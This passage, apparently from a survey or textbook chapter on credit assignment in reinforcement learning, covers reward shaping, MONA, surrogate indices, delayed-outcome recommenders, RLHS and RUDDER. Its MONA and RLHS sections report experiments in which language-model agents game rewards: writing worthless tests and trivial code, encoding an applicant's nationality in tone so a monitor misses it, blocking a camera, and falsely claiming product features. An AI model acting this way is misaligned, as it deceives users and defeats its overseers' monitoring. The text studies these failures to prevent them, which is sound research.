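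The potential at the end of an episode also matters. In the example, the forecast must drop from 0.4 to 0 at the end, which gives a bonus of −0.4, and the real reward of 1 brings the third action's score to +0.6. If the designers instead leave out the real reward and keep the predictor's last forecast, an agent that fails the task but leaves behind something the predictor rates at 0.9 collects 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

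Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any bonus that doesn't come from a potential can make a bad policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one needs to know more about the environment. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known failures of reward bonuses to using bonuses of this kind.

Shaping can still affect how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these bonuses makes the same updates as an agent without them whose estimated action values start out at the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at those values, and a bad guess slows learning. A good one can extend the credit horizon early in training, before a late reward has affected the value estimates of early states, without changing the objective horizon.

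The bonus cannot change the best policy over a full episode, but it can if the agent optimises only one step. Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so a one-step agent picks the action with the highest r + γ Φ(s⁺). Φ is then the only thing that accounts for rewards after the immediate one, so errors in Φ can change which action the agent picks.

### Frozen and refitted predictors

Real consequences can still correct such an agent only if someone updates the predictor. A *frozen* predictor keeps the same parameters throughout training. After each round, engineers retrain a *refitted* predictor on the outcomes of the latest episodes.

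For example, the founder's third plan from earlier was to promise a feature that the company can't build. A frozen predictor whose only input is whether there is a customer rates this plan at 0.2, when its true value is 0.02. A policy trained on the predictor's forecasts keeps choosing the plan, no matter how many companies fail.

Now suppose that engineers refit the predictor after every round and that it can distinguish a reckless promise from a sound sale. After the third plan's failures are recorded, the refitted predictor rates that plan at 0.02, and the next round of training moves the policy to the better honest plan, which succeeds 16% of the time. The correction comes one round late, which means a delay of ten years if each outcome takes ten years, unless the engineers find an earlier sign of success to train on.

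Refitting is much less useful if the predictor's input contains too little information. Suppose the input is still only whether a company has a customer. After refitting on the failures, the predictor gives companies with customers a 2% chance of success and still gives those without customers 10%. The policy therefore switches to the plan least likely to land a customer, which is the worse of the two honest plans. After refitting on the companies from that round, the predictor again treats customers as a good sign, and the policy returns to the reckless promise.

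Refitting the predictor can also restore a long horizon to training that optimizes only one step ahead. Each refit estimates outcomes under the current policy, and each round of training improves the policy against that estimate. In small problems with exact estimates, repeating these two steps leads to a policy that is optimal over the whole episode. This is desirable if the designer trusts the measured outcomes. It is a problem if the agent can score well without doing good work, because training on the refitted predictor will eventually reward that too.

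### MONA

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a forecast as the reward to keep an agent from learning long plans that its overseers don't understand. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. A hack is *multi-step* if it needs at least two steps and no single step is enough alone, such as writing worthless tests and then writing code that passes them.

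An ordinary agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected sum of all later ones. A MONA agent learns to maximise

immediate reward(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The objective counts no later reward. A step here ends when the environment responds or gives a reward, so for a language model it can be a whole message.

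MONA's training target has the same form as a one-step bootstrap target, with the overseer's forecast in the critic's place. But a critic learns from later rewards, so if a hack leads to high reward, the critic will learn to value its first step. In MONA, approval can't depend on what happened after the action, so the first step of a hack gets extra approval only if it looks useful to the overseer.

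In the delayed-choice task, an overseer who foresees the late reward gives waiting an approval score of 1, and the agent learns to wait through one-step updates, whatever the value of T. If the overseer gives waiting a score of 0.05, the agent takes the reward of 0.1 instead, even if every episode in which it waited ended with a reward of 1.

### What the theorem on incentives covers

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with a diagram whose arrows represent causal influence. An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could do better on its objective by controlling that quantity. According to an earlier result, the agent has this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through the quantity, to something that counts toward the objective.

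In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths lead from the action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive over all those states and rewards. MONA's objective counts only the immediate reward and the approval, so the agent has control incentives over those two and the state its action directly produces, but not over later states or rewards.

The proof takes only a few lines because the diagram has no arrow from later states to the approval. If the overseer looks at what happened next before approving, that arrow exists and the incentive returns. Even when the theorem holds, the agent still has a reason to manipulate the overseer within a single step, for example by making a bad action sound wise.

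The theorem describes the objective, which a trained network may not match. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning doesn't encourage, for example because it picked up a character elsewhere in training. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained myopically might still learn to optimise internally. MONA sets the objective and credit horizons to one step, but the motivational horizon remains an open question.

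### Three environments

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. A second copy of the model grades whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem. The reward for the code is the share of the model's own tests that it passes, minus 0.002 per character. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the problems for training to improve it.

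Ordinary training passes the code's reward back to the tests. After about 500 training steps, the agent answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, on an already sorted list, and code that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later, the agent mostly repeated one test and wrote code that returned a constant. MONA rewarded the tests only for their own grade, and the agent sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA scored lower on the measured reward but higher on good-quality hidden tests.

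The second environment tests for hidden reasoning. The model must summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. In the made-up data, the correct answer matches the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

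MONA reached roughly that level, and ordinary training exceeded it. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never reacted to either agent. Changing only the nationality in each application greatly reduced the ordinary agent's reward but had no effect on MONA's. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through its tone, by describing the same finances more doubtfully for English applicants, who are always rejected in the data, than for Welsh ones.

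In one experiment the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still encoded it in the tone, so the monitor wasn't the reason for the hiding. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality, so it learned to signal it indirectly first.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The second box adds 1, while step penalties total at most 0.5 over the 50-step limit, so the hack always increases the total reward if there is time for it.

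*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the MONA team released. An agent trained with ordinary PPO hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and the policy unlearned the hack. This suggests that MONA removes the incentive to hack and doesn't just steer exploration away from it.

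These experiments are a fair test of the incentive argument, because both methods received the same reward signals in the two language-model environments. They are much weaker evidence that overseers can give good approval. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the overseer knew the solution. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and grading the first step didn't require looking far ahead.

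### How good the approval has to be

The researchers added random noise to the approval in Camera Dropbox to imitate a fallible overseer. As the noise grew, the fully myopic agent failed at the task more often. They could compensate with a longer optimisation horizon, which counts the real rewards of the next M steps and adds the approval only after that. This is an n-step target with an overseer in place of the critic. A larger M made the agent more capable but also more likely to hack. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did well without hacking at some values of M.

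Unlike a discount, the cut-off gives no weight to rewards after M steps, however large. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because the first steps of a longer hack can also happen to earn reward within M steps. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example in which a one-step agent earns the maximum of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91.

Without any approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than with very noisy approval, presumably because a noisy overseer sometimes approves the steps of a hack by mistake. So if an overseer's judgment is close to random, it may be safer not to use it.

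At the other extreme, suppose the approval is exactly the expected later reward under some expert's policy. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's expected measured reward is then at least as high as the expert's from every state, and optimal if the expert is optimal. In principle, an agent trained this way can do better than one that imitates the expert. But if the expert in Camera Dropbox were a policy that blocks the camera, then by the same theorem MONA would be at least as good at hacking. The safety depends on the source of the approval, and the one-step objective only preserves it.

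### When the approval depends on outcomes

A natural way to improve the approval is to base it on what happens next. In the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent being trained still made its own loan decisions, but the reward for them didn't count toward the summary, so the agent gained nothing from coordinating with its later self. It learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the summary anyway, and the tone influenced the frozen copy. Changing the nationality in the applications again changed the agent's decisions.

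The copy was frozen, so freezing the parameters is not enough. The approval must not come from consequences that the overseer didn't foresee. A frozen model that acts out the next step produces such consequences, as does a predictor refitted to later outcomes.

Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to approve an agent's actions, from safer to riskier. In the safest version, overseers ask whether the action would help if they finished the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task, without seeing what the agent does next. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. Riskier options are to delegate the forecast to a stronger predictor, try out the rest of the task in a simulator, or let the agent finish the task in reality and reward it for the result,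 which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Better forecasts can make MONA less safe. If the overseer used a prediction market to judge loan summaries, traders might notice the nationality encoded in the tone and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. Engineers want a critic to forecast the measured reward accurately, but MONA needs forecasts from someone who would object to how the agent gets the reward.

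### Costs and replications

The main drawback of MONA's design is that a good move gets no approval if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and understood only after the game. They see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose hacks developers can still mostly detect and fix.

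That makes it hard to know when to start using MONA. It is most valuable when the developer can't see the agent's hacks, but then the developer will mostly notice that the agent has become less capable. The overseer also has to do much of the credit assignment. To judge whether a research agent should run an expensive experiment, for example, somebody has to estimate its value before the results are in, while ordinary training can base the reward on the results.

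MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise choosing steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, though they expect this to be a tight constraint for very capable agents. They also report a failed experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Ordinary training never converged on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent, so the experiment could not compare the two methods.

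Heath tried to replace the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with a learned one. He trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the reward. The best calibrated version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. If those are steps in the grid, that is around 31 full-length episodes.

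As Heath says, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to hack, so the zero hacking rate is weak evidence of safety. He also ran most configurations only once. Another limitation is that one of the classifiers learned from examples of hacking. An overseer who can label hacks could penalise them directly, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody recognises them. A better test would train the approval model only on judgments of which actions look useful, and then train the agent long enough for it to find the hack.

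## Predicting outcomes that have not arrived yet

A music service that recommends a new podcast needs about two months to learn whether the listener kept coming back to it. By then it has recommended the same podcast to many other people. Waiting for the result slows learning, while training on clicks teaches the system to get clicks, whether or not listeners come back. Engineers can instead fit a model on past cases with known results and use it to predict a new case's delayed result from early signs. The prediction serves as a bootstrap target or as the reward, so its errors can change what the policy learns.

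Sutton's account of the startup depends on forecasts like these. Economists and internet companies have checked some of them against what eventually happened.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a method for policies whose effects take years to appear. It combines two data sets. The older one records people's early measures, such as test scores, and their late outcome, such as whether they finished high school. The newer one comes from an experiment and records who got the treatment and what their early measures were, but the late outcome is still unknown. The method then works as follows:

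1. In the older data, fit the late outcome Y on the early measures S and background characteristics X. The result is the surrogate index, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Put the early measures of each person in the experiment into μ to forecast that person's late outcome.
3. Subtract the average forecast for the untreated group from the average for the treated group.

Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 3 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point predicts a graduation rate 0.4 percentage points higher, and each reading point 0.2, the forecast gain in the graduation rate is 3 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 percentage points.

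In reinforcement-learning terms, the index is a critic that engineers train on Monte Carlo returns from other people's behaviour and then freeze. It doesn't pass values back step by step, so it avoids the errors that accumulate in TD learning.

### Nine years of job-training results

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme of the late 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, a randomised trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues set these long-term results aside and tried to forecast them from the first few quarters, using an index fitted on 13,725 people in three other counties.

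| Quarters of Riverside data | Average effect so far (points) | Forecast of the nine-year effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the forecast was close to the true 6.4 points. The earnings forecast was also close, at $239 a quarter compared with a true $249. The average effect up to that point was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's benefit later faded. That average took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the true effect.

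The nine-year average includes the six quarters that the forecast used, which account for about 2 of the 6 points (11.7 × 6/36). For the other 30 quarters, which the index had to predict, the forecast implies an average effect of 5.0 points, close to the true effect of 5.3.

However, all four counties took part in the same trial, so the test shows only that the relation between early and late employment carried over from some counties to another. To use the index after six quarters, an analyst would have needed data on people whose nine years were already over, and the test doesn't show that a relation from the late 1970s would still have held.

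### How a forecast gets the sign wrong

Besides a fair experiment, the method needs two conditions. The first, *surrogacy*, is that once you know a person's early measures and background, knowing whether they got the treatment doesn't help you predict their late outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice stated this condition for clinical trials in 1989. In causal terms, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures. The second condition, *comparability*, is that early measures and background predict the late outcome in the same way in the old data and the new. You can't tell whether either condition holds from the two data sets alone.

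Athey and colleagues could check both assumptions, surrogacy and comparability, because they had the full nine years of results. With one quarter of early data, surrogacy clearly failed, since treated people later worked 5.2 points more than their early measures predicted. With six quarters, this gap shrank to 0.4 points, which is within the noise. Comparability failed even with six quarters, because people in Riverside worked about 1 point less than people elsewhere with the same early measures. If that shortfall was similar in the treated and untreated groups, it cancelled when one group's result was subtracted from the other's.

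A made-up example shows what happens when surrogacy fails badly. Suppose an app's engineers are considering extra reminders to increase monthly visits a year from now. In the old data, each extra visit in the first week predicts 0.5 extra monthly visits a year later. Reminders raise first-week visits by 4, so the index forecasts a gain of 4 × 0.5 = +2 monthly visits. Those early visits do build a habit that adds 2 monthly visits. But the reminders also annoy people, which first-week visits don't measure, and the annoyance reduces monthly visits a year later by 3. The true effect is 2 − 3 = −1 monthly visit.

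A policy trained on this forecast learns to send more reminders, even though each one does harm. An early sign of the annoyance would help. Suppose users mute one more type of notification on average, and in the old data each muted type predicts 3 fewer monthly visits among people with the same number of early visits. An index that includes both measures forecasts a change of 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 3 = −1 monthly visits, a year before the loss occurs.

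Surrogacy can fail even when every effect passes through the early measures. People with more free time visit an app more both this week and next year, so part of the 0.5 reflects differences between people that a reminder can't create. If only 0.2 of it is causal, the 4 extra visits produce a gain of 0.8 instead of 2. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that this confounding makes forecasts too optimistic and can hide a fall in retention when engagement rises. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes another way to correct for such unobserved causes.

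### How often early and late effects disagree

Internet companies run thousands of experiments a year and let a few continue for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

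Some known reversals took much longer than two months, though. Facebook switched off several quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month this group was more active by most measures, but after two years it was less active. In another Facebook experiment, sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the site at first but had increased it a year later. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell 0.5% in three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. Policies trained on the early results would have learned to show the clickbait, send the extra notifications and promote the trashy videos.

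Reversals may also be more common than the specialists' experience suggests. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop experiments with very large early effects, so the experiments that run long are not a representative sample. They also note that there is little systematic public evidence.

Optimising a forecast makes the problem worse. One participant described companies that find a link between engagement on day 7 and on day 60, and then send a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement rises, but it no longer predicts day-60 engagement as it did before. A reinforcement-learning agent searches for whatever raises its forecast, so it is likely to find such actions even if nobody intended it to.

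Companies can reduce confounding by fitting the relation on past experiments instead of on differences between users. They compare each experiment's early effect with its late effect. A simple regression of one on the other is biased, because a treated group that happens to contain unusually active users looks better both early and late. Even fake experiments, with users shuffled at random between the groups, produce a strong relation. One remedy is to split each experiment's users in two and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other, so that the same chance difference between groups can't affect both. But this approach needs at least as many long experiments as the index has measures, and many companies have too few.

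The participants also found it hard to beat the simplest forecast, which is the early effect on the same metric. In GAIN, that forecast would have had the right sign but been nearly twice the right size. The right sign is enough to decide whether to launch one change, but an agent choosing among many actions also needs to predict which effects last. An action with an early effect of 3 that fades to 1 is worse in the long run than one with a steady effect of 2.

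*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) provides some evidence of this. The study trained policies for targeting customers and judged them by revenue over 18 months. Policies trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. A policy trained on a surrogate index did about as well as one trained on the actual 18-month revenue, although Sigerson and colleagues caution that this comparison had little statistical power.

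### Recommending before the results are in

Recommender systems face the same delay with every new item. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, use the example of predicting whether a customer will finish an ebook within 90 days of buying it. A day after the sale, the shop can see how far the customer has read. Their method splits the forecast into two parts:

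P(outcome | book) = Σ P(outcome | early sign) × P(early sign | book)

The sum runs over the possible early signs. Suppose 60% of a new book's buyers reach the first third within a day. If half of those readers and 10% of the others usually finish, the forecast is that 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 34% of buyers will finish. The shop can learn the 60% after a day and estimate the other two numbers from all its older books.

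Mann and colleagues proved that, with this method, the extra error from having to learn grows with D + N, where D is the delay, counted in predictions, and N is the number of items. Without early signs, it can grow with D × N. For a delay of 1,000 predictions and 100 items, the error would scale with 1,100 instead of 100,000, ignoring other factors. The proof assumes the surrogacy condition, that the book affects the outcome only through the early sign. In a simulation where the early signs were pure noise, the method usually did worse than one that ignored them.

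A second version adds a correction for each item, which it learns as the late outcomes arrive. This version predicted best in two tests, one on whether a GitHub project would get at least three updates in the next three weeks and one on customers' engagement with items from an online marketplace. The tests measured the accuracy of the predictions but didn't use them to choose recommendations, so they don't show whether long-term results would improve.

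*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) tested choices about which podcasts to recommend, using data from Spotify. The reward for recommending a podcast was the number of days on which the listener returned to it in the 59 days after first hearing it. The model learned from 200 older podcasts how engagement on each day relates to engagement on later days. Its forecast for a new podcast starts at the average for the older ones and moves up or down with the engagement so far, moving further when more listeners have tried the podcast. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half of the variation between podcasts, and a month explained 95%.

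The system also tracks how uncertain each forecast is. For each recommendation, it draws a plausible value for every podcast from its current probability distribution and recommends the podcast with the highest value. Podcasts with uncertain forecasts therefore still have a chance of being recommended, and one poor early forecast is less likely to rule out a good podcast.

McDonald and colleagues simulated 180 days of podcast recommendations from recorded listening data. A system that waited for the full result chose without feedback for the first two months. One that used only whether listeners came back the next day did well for a month, but then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong podcasts. The forecasting system performed almost as well as a hypothetical one given the full result immediately.

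In another paper with the main title *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report a live experiment at Spotify comparing a recommender that used these gradually arriving signals with one that didn't. They describe the benefits as large, and Spotify now uses the idea in its main recommender. This is good evidence that forecasts can help a deployed system when rewards are delayed by two months.

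Spotify's task is also unusually favourable. Each day of listening counts toward the total reward, so the early signs are part of the outcome. If a podcast attracts people and then bores them, the later days show it, and the actual result replaces the forecast within 60 days. The reminder app has neither advantage, because its early visits are not part of the late outcome, which isn't known for a year.

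### Showing raters a simulated future

In RLHF, a human rater often has to predict the outcome. For example, a rater who judges an assistant's shopping advice right after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's own words influence that guess. Training can then reward the assistant for raising false hopes. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), which shows raters a simulated outcome before they judge.

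In the main experiment, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer and simulates what happens after the purchase. It compares pairs of conversations either immediately after the decision or after learning, for example, whether the product meets the requirement. The true score is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

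When trained with PPO on immediate ratings, a 7-billion-parameter assistant averaged 0.97 for satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true score was −0.71. It had learned to claim features that the products lacked. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the true score was +0.18. The true score was still +0.12 when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes.

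Liang and colleagues then tested a similar pair of assistants on 200 people. Satisfaction right after the decision was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the assistant trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, satisfaction fell to 2.65 for the first assistant but was 3.71 for the second. The assistant trained with hindsight also had a higher true score (+0.43 versus −0.16) and a lower regret rate (23% versus 64%), based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

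Their explanation is that the simulator never receives the assistant's sales talk, so its errors don't depend on what the assistant said. This removes the reward for misleading the rater about the outcome. But the errors can still depend on what the customer buys. If the simulator predicts that a fragile brand will last for years, the assistant gains by recommending that brand, even if it does so honestly.

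Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight over N steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is about 36 after 100 steps and falls below 1 only after about 458 steps. It covers only the consequences that come after the simulation stops, not mistakes in the simulated steps. Without a discount, there is no bound.

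The experiments are strong evidence that simulated hindsight can make an assistant more honest about facts that a simulator can supply, but they provide little evidence about whether it can replace a long wait. A television already has or lacks 8K resolution when the customer buys it, and the human participants learned the answer within the same session. Simulating whether a career change works out would require a model of how such changes turn out, which would have the same problems as a surrogate index. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long processes with many stages.

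### Which distant effects get through

A forecast can be used to assign credit to an action, however long the delay, if the action's effect shows up in early measures and similar past cases led to similar outcomes. The forecast leaves out harms and benefits that the early measures miss, however large. It also misjudges actions, such as clickbait, that produce the usual early signs for a new reason.

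The data used to fit the forecast also set the objective horizon. Spotify's reward counts 59 days, so it doesn't fall when a podcast makes people cancel their subscription in the fourth month, just as if the reinforcement learning episode had ended before then. Counting later results requires fitting the forecast to older cases. To forecast ten-year outcomes for startups, an investor has to use data on companies founded at least ten years ago, and the relation between early customers and later success may have changed since then. Longer delays therefore make comparability harder to satisfy, even if the early measures are good.

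Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even a few such experiments can show whether an index forecasts well, although fitting a new index takes many more. Designers could check an agent trained on forecasts the same way, by following some of its early decisions to their real outcomes.

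## Redistributing credit after the episode has ended

A learner that relies on a forecast assigns credit before the outcome is known. Once an episode is over, the learner has the outcome and a record of every step, and several methods use that record to assign credit directly to the steps that mattered. Credit for a late reward then doesn't have to pass through the value of every state in between, as it does in TD learning. But these methods need a model to estimate which steps mattered, and errors in that estimate become errors in the credit.

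### Turning predictions into new rewards

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposed redistributing an episode's reward across its steps. The method trains an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, on finished episodes whose returns are known. The LSTM processes each episode step by step and predicts the whole episode's return at every step. The change in its prediction at each step becomes the new reward for that step.

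Suppose the predictions after three actions are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the real return is 1. The actions get new rewards of 0.7, −0.1 and +0.3, and a correction of 0.1 at the end brings the total to 1. In the delayed-choice task, a well-trained network predicts 1 as soon as the agent waits and keeps that prediction during the idle steps, so the agent gets the reward for waiting immediately, for any T.

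Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two tasks *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return from the start in both. Return-equivalent tasks therefore have the same optimal policies. With no discount, RUDDER meets a stricter condition, because the new rewards and the correction add up to the old return in every episode. The optimal policies then stay the same however bad the predictions are. Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policies, for a similar reason.

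However, this guarantee and RUDDER's speed come from different ways of using the new rewards. An agent that maximises their sum keeps the original objective. In the example, the rewards from the second action onward add up to −0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is the real return minus the 0.7 predicted before that action. This sum is a Monte Carlo return minus a baseline, so it still contains all the noise from later steps.

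RUDDER learns faster when it judges each action only by that action's own new reward. This works if the new rewards that come later average zero after every action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call such a redistribution *optimal* and prove that it requires the new reward at each step to equal, on average,

q(s_t, a_t) − q(s_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

which is the rise in expected return from one step to the next. If the predictions are wrong, judging an action by its own reward alone is biased, as with any inaccurate bootstrap target. Some versions of RUDDER therefore also estimate the later rewards.

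The predictor could also get the return right without giving any credit to the action that caused it. If the final state contains everything needed to predict the return, the network can ignore the earlier steps. To prevent this, RUDDER gives the network the differences between consecutive steps, so that no single input summarises the past. Memory also helps, because a network without it has to estimate the return afresh at every step, and each fluctuation in the estimate can be mistaken for credit. An LSTM's prediction mostly stays the same until the LSTM stores new information.

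*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2019) uses a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to split the return among the steps of an episode. The reward assigned to a step can depend only on that step and earlier ones. If the assigned rewards add up to 0.9 and the real return is 1, the method credits the missing 0.1 to every action in the episode. This keeps the average update correct even when the split is poor, but the part of the return that the Transformer can't explain is as noisy as before.

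### What the delay experiment measured

The RUDDER paper claims that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. One of its experiments, a task called The Choice, provides a way to check this. Only the agent's first action matters, because one of the two options earns a bonus. The agent then moves at random between states, some of which add to or subtract from the final reward. These random amounts average zero, and the agent receives the total only at the end.

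The table gives the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, until the agent reliably chose the better first action. The original caption calls the task a grid world, but the numbers are for The Choice. The Q-learning agent used traces, which pass part of each TD error back to earlier steps.

| Delay (steps) | Q-learning with traces | Monte Carlo | RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66,141 | 10,921 | 3,520 |
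| 20 | 171,572 | 22,911 | 3,814 |
| 30 | 305,894 | 41,922 | 3,667 |
| 35 | 383,422 | 50,464 | 3,850 |

At a delay of 40, Q-learning needed about 467,000 episodes, seven times as many as at a delay of 10. The count therefore grows roughly as the delay to the power 1.4. If growth were exponential, every ten extra steps of delay would multiply the count by the same factor, but the factor falls from 2.6 to 1.8 to 1.5. RUDDER's advantage is large and increases with the delay, but these counts don't support the exponential claim.

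The theorem behind the claim assumes that all value estimates start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and the learning rate α is below 1. It shows that the estimate i steps before the last one gets its first update no earlier than episode i, and that this update is α^(i+1) times the reward. It also shows that, with eligibility traces, the share of an error passed back k steps shrinks as (γλ)^k.

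This describes the first update, not how long learning takes. In the chain calculation for TD learning, a state 100 steps from the end has an estimate of 10^−100 after its first update at α = 0.1. The estimate still reaches half its true value after about 1,000 episodes, and the number of episodes needed grows only in proportion to the delay. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the growth isn't exponential when an agent always follows the same path. They say their claim is about agents whose paths vary, but their proof doesn't use that variation.

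RUDDER's count stays flat because the LSTM's inputs include the chance events that follow the first action. When the agent enters a state that adds to the final reward, the LSTM's prediction rises, and RUDDER assigns the extra reward to that step instead of the first action. Monte Carlo learning credits the first action with all of the extra reward, which adds noise that grows with the number of steps. An accurate critic would also remove this noise. The LSTM used for this task also had no forget gate, which suits a reward that accumulates over the episode.

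Another task, Trace-Back, resembles the delayed choice. Moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of 20 moves, while any other start gives 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this much faster than Q-learning and several kinds of reward shaping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues left Monte Carlo learning out of the comparison and say it solves the task very quickly, because later moves add no noise to the return.

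*RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards* compares PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games. With RUDDER, PPO learned faster on average in 32 games and finished with a higher score in 29, only slightly more than half. The gains were clearer in four games chosen for their delayed rewards, including Bowling. For these games, the LSTM was trained on chunks of 500 frames, so redistribution could not move credit back further than that. The paper also notes that LSTMs have problems with very long sequences. RUDDER removes the long chain of value estimates, but its predictor still has to retain information about the early action until the reward arrives.

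### Using memory to skip the delay

*Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced Temporal Value Transport, which uses the agent's own memories to decide which earlier moments get credit. The agent stores its experiences in an external memory and learns which of them to look up at each step. When it strongly recalls a moment from long ago, the method adds a share of the critic's value at the time of recall to the reward at the remembered moment.

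Suppose an agent picks up a key, spends a long time collecting apples, and then reaches a locked door with a reward behind it. If the agent recalls picking up the key when it is at the door, that earlier action gets direct credit for the value of being there. The apples add no noise to this credit, and the credit doesn't shrink with the time spent collecting them.

The agent has to recall the right moment, though. If it never recalls the key, the key gets no extra credit, and if it recalls an irrelevant memory at the door, that memory gets credit. The method also adds reward instead of moving it, so recalling the key twice could credit it twice. Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that the method therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same. An agent could learn to prefer events that it will later remember over events that earn real reward.

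*Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) replaces recall with a regression. A model learns to predict each reward from the current state and all earlier states in the episode:

r(t) ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) × [c(s_0) + c(s_1) + … + c(s_{t−1})]

Here b is the part of the reward predicted from the current state alone, c is the contribution of an earlier state, and g sets how much the earlier states matter now. The agent then receives c(s) as an extra reward, the *synthetic return*, whenever it visits state s. If opening the door gives a reward only when the agent has been to the key, the model can learn a large c for the key, and the number of steps between the key and the door doesn't appear in the formula.

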